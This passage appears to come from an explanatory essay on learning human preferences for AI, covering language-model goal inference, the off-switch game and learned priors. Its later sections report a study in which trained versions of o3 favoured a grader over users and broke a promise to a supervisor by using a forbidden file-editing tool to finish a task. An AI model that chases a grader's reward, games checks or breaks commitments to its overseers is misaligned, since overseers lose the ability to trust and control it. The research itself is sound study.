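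A language model can also propose the goals themselves. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games to goals that people state in ordinary language and revise as they talk. A shopper might start by asking for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12, then rule out dairy. The paper's program, GOOD, has a language model suggest possible goals, drop those that no longer fit and compare the rest in pairs. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a version in which the language model also simulates the user under each candidate goal, which supplies the likelihoods for Bayes' rule.

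Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the list of 20 candidates included the right answer, the pairwise method always ranked it first. When the language model had to write the candidates itself, the method was right only 33% of the time, about the same as models that answered without a list. A language model may therefore be very good at picking the right goal from a list but still fail to generate it.

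### When the agent already knows the answer

A learned prior strengthens Christiano's point that an AI is unlikely to kill everyone out of uncertainty about what people want. An agent that had learned its prior from human writing wouldn't pour 10,000 litres of water on a vegetable bed or wonder whether people mind being burned. Sceptics who rely on the lava example are therefore assuming an agent with an unusually ignorant prior.

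The same knowledge weakens the proponents' case. In the off-switch game, suppose an action is worth −20 with probability p and +10 otherwise. Waiting for approval is worth 20 × p more than acting at once. That is 4 points if p is 20%, but only 0.002 if p is one in 10,000, and almost any interruption would reduce the payoff by more than that. A well-informed agent has little reason to wait, so people can't count on its uncertainty to keep it correctable.

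Agents may still be unsure how to weigh one good against another, or what a particular person wants. Language models are less helpful with these questions. FLEX relies on common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones.

### Where the text runs out

Human writing records people's judgements about situations they have met or imagined. The experiments with learned priors all use situations of this kind, involving coffee, laptops, trains and restaurants, so they don't show what a language model would contribute in an unprecedented one.

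A language model's prior can do badly even on familiar subjects. The American and Chinese car buyers answered the same survey. On the score that penalises confident mistakes, the language model's prior beat the uninformed one for the Americans but did worse than it for the Chinese. The Chinese buyers may have been harder to predict, since the survey priors also predicted them less well. But their survey prior still beat the uninformed one, so it contained useful information that the language model's prior lacked.

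The total amount of text is probably sufficient. In the extreme case that Marklund and colleagues analysed, people had to supply at least 2.3 billion bits (about 290 megabytes), and language models train on far more text than that. However, the calculation counts only information about the value of outcomes the agent could bring about. A million descriptions of house fires, for example, would provide little information about whether people would want to merge their minds with a machine.

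A language model will answer a question about merging minds by drawing analogies with cases in its training text, but nobody has evidence about which analogy is right. A prior over programs has a similar weakness, because its predictions for untested cases depend on the choice of programming language. The ranges the model gave for ordinary train journeys were already far too narrow, so designers can't count on it to express more doubt about strange questions.

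### Choosing the data and the question

Designers who use a learned prior still have to decide what to ask, and each question could give the robot a different prior. Suppose they ask a language model what reward an engineer like Alice would write for a garden robot. A truthful answer might leave out lava, because engineers do forget it. If they ask what she would want the robot to do near lava, the answer is to keep away. They could also ask what would be best for her, or what she would approve of after a month's thought.

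Arcanjo and colleagues had to choose which trade-offs to ask about, what weight to give the reference unit and how wide to make the bell curves. They tuned the widths on 100 Swiss travellers. The choice of model also mattered. Most of the alternative models they tried predicted choices about equally well, but one, Gemma-3-12B, produced implausibly large sums of money. On two of the three datasets in that comparison, its prior scored worse than the uninformed prior on a measure that penalises confident mistakes.

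The regress therefore continues, but with fewer and simpler inputs. A designer can write a question in one sentence and check the answers against real choices wherever she has some. Mistakes may be harder to see, though, because a learned prior is spread over billions of numbers inside a network, while anyone who reads the robot's code can find a hand-written 5% and object to it. Having the language model write its conclusions down would partly remedy this. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn expert demonstrations into a reward function in ordinary code, which people can read and test.

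### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

A model can predict human wishes accurately without trying to fulfil them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap in o3, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning with an automated grader scoring its answers. The team calls a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They tested versions saved at four stages of a training run that included no safety training.

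At each stage, the team made two copies of the model and trained them further on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite one. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then favoured the style it had learned the grader rewards, the model was putting the grader's preference above the users'. Each copy had to learn both preferences because a model that learned only the grader's might assume that users shared it.

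The later versions sided with the grader more on average across 14 coding tests. The results changed much less when the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), includes a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool it needed to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

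| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a transcript the team chose as an illustration, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leaders regard a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and broke its promise.

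A better prior over human preferences wouldn't have helped, because the model already accurately represented what its developers wanted but followed the reward instead. This is the reverse of inverse reward design, in which an agent treats the reward as evidence of its designers' intent and acts on that intent.

The percentages don't show how often released models break promises, because these versions had no safety training and the beliefs were artificial. Other companies' models provide related evidence. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs that its model Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Awareness alone doesn't show that the model was acting to please the grader.

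Developers who want to know what a model is pursuing face their own version of the planner problem. If the grader rewards exactly what they intend, a model that pursues their intentions and one that pursues the grader's reward behave identically, so good behaviour in training can't show which one they have. This also matters for learned priors, because a reward-seeking model asked about human values may give the answer it predicts a grader will reward, and designers would notice only when they could judge the answer independently.

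### How leading models are trained

In late 2026, companies typically train a leading model to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that a grader scores highly. The grader may be an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, or a reward model, which is a second network trained on people's comparisons to predict which answers they prefer. Højmark and colleagues write that every leading laboratory is increasing its use of reinforcement learning.

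A reward model usually relies on the same assumption about noisy human choices as inverse reward design, but it is far from explicit Bayesian reward inference because training produces one best-fitting reward instead of a posterior over many. Some researchers measure how much the people who supply the comparisons disagree, but Singha points out that developers typically discard this uncertainty and train the agent as if the predicted reward were correct. AssistanceZero comes closer to the Bayesian ideal, but only in Minecraft. Ma and colleagues attribute many failures of current language-model agents to poor tracking of uncertainty, since these agents often settle on a guess about the user's goal early in a conversation and don't recover when it is wrong.

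Parts of the debate still apply to these models. A grader is a proxy, so it can leave out things that people value, and a capable model may sacrifice them. Reward models depend on a model of human choice, so the results about getting that model wrong apply directly to them.

The arguments about deference don't carry over as easily to models trained in the ordinary way. The off-switch theorem and Yudkowsky's reply both concern an agent that has a probability distribution over rewards and chooses the action with the highest expected value. Ordinary training doesn't build in such a distribution or guarantee that the model will maximise anything. A coding assistant that asks before deleting a file may simply have learned that graders favour asking, so whether it asks is not evidence for or against Russell's theory.

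A model might still learn to make such inferences by itself, and researchers can train it to. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares language models that help book flights with an ideal Bayesian assistant, which updates its beliefs about a traveller after each choice she makes. But this training teaches a model to infer preferences, and the late version of o3 broke its promises even though it knew what its developers wanted.
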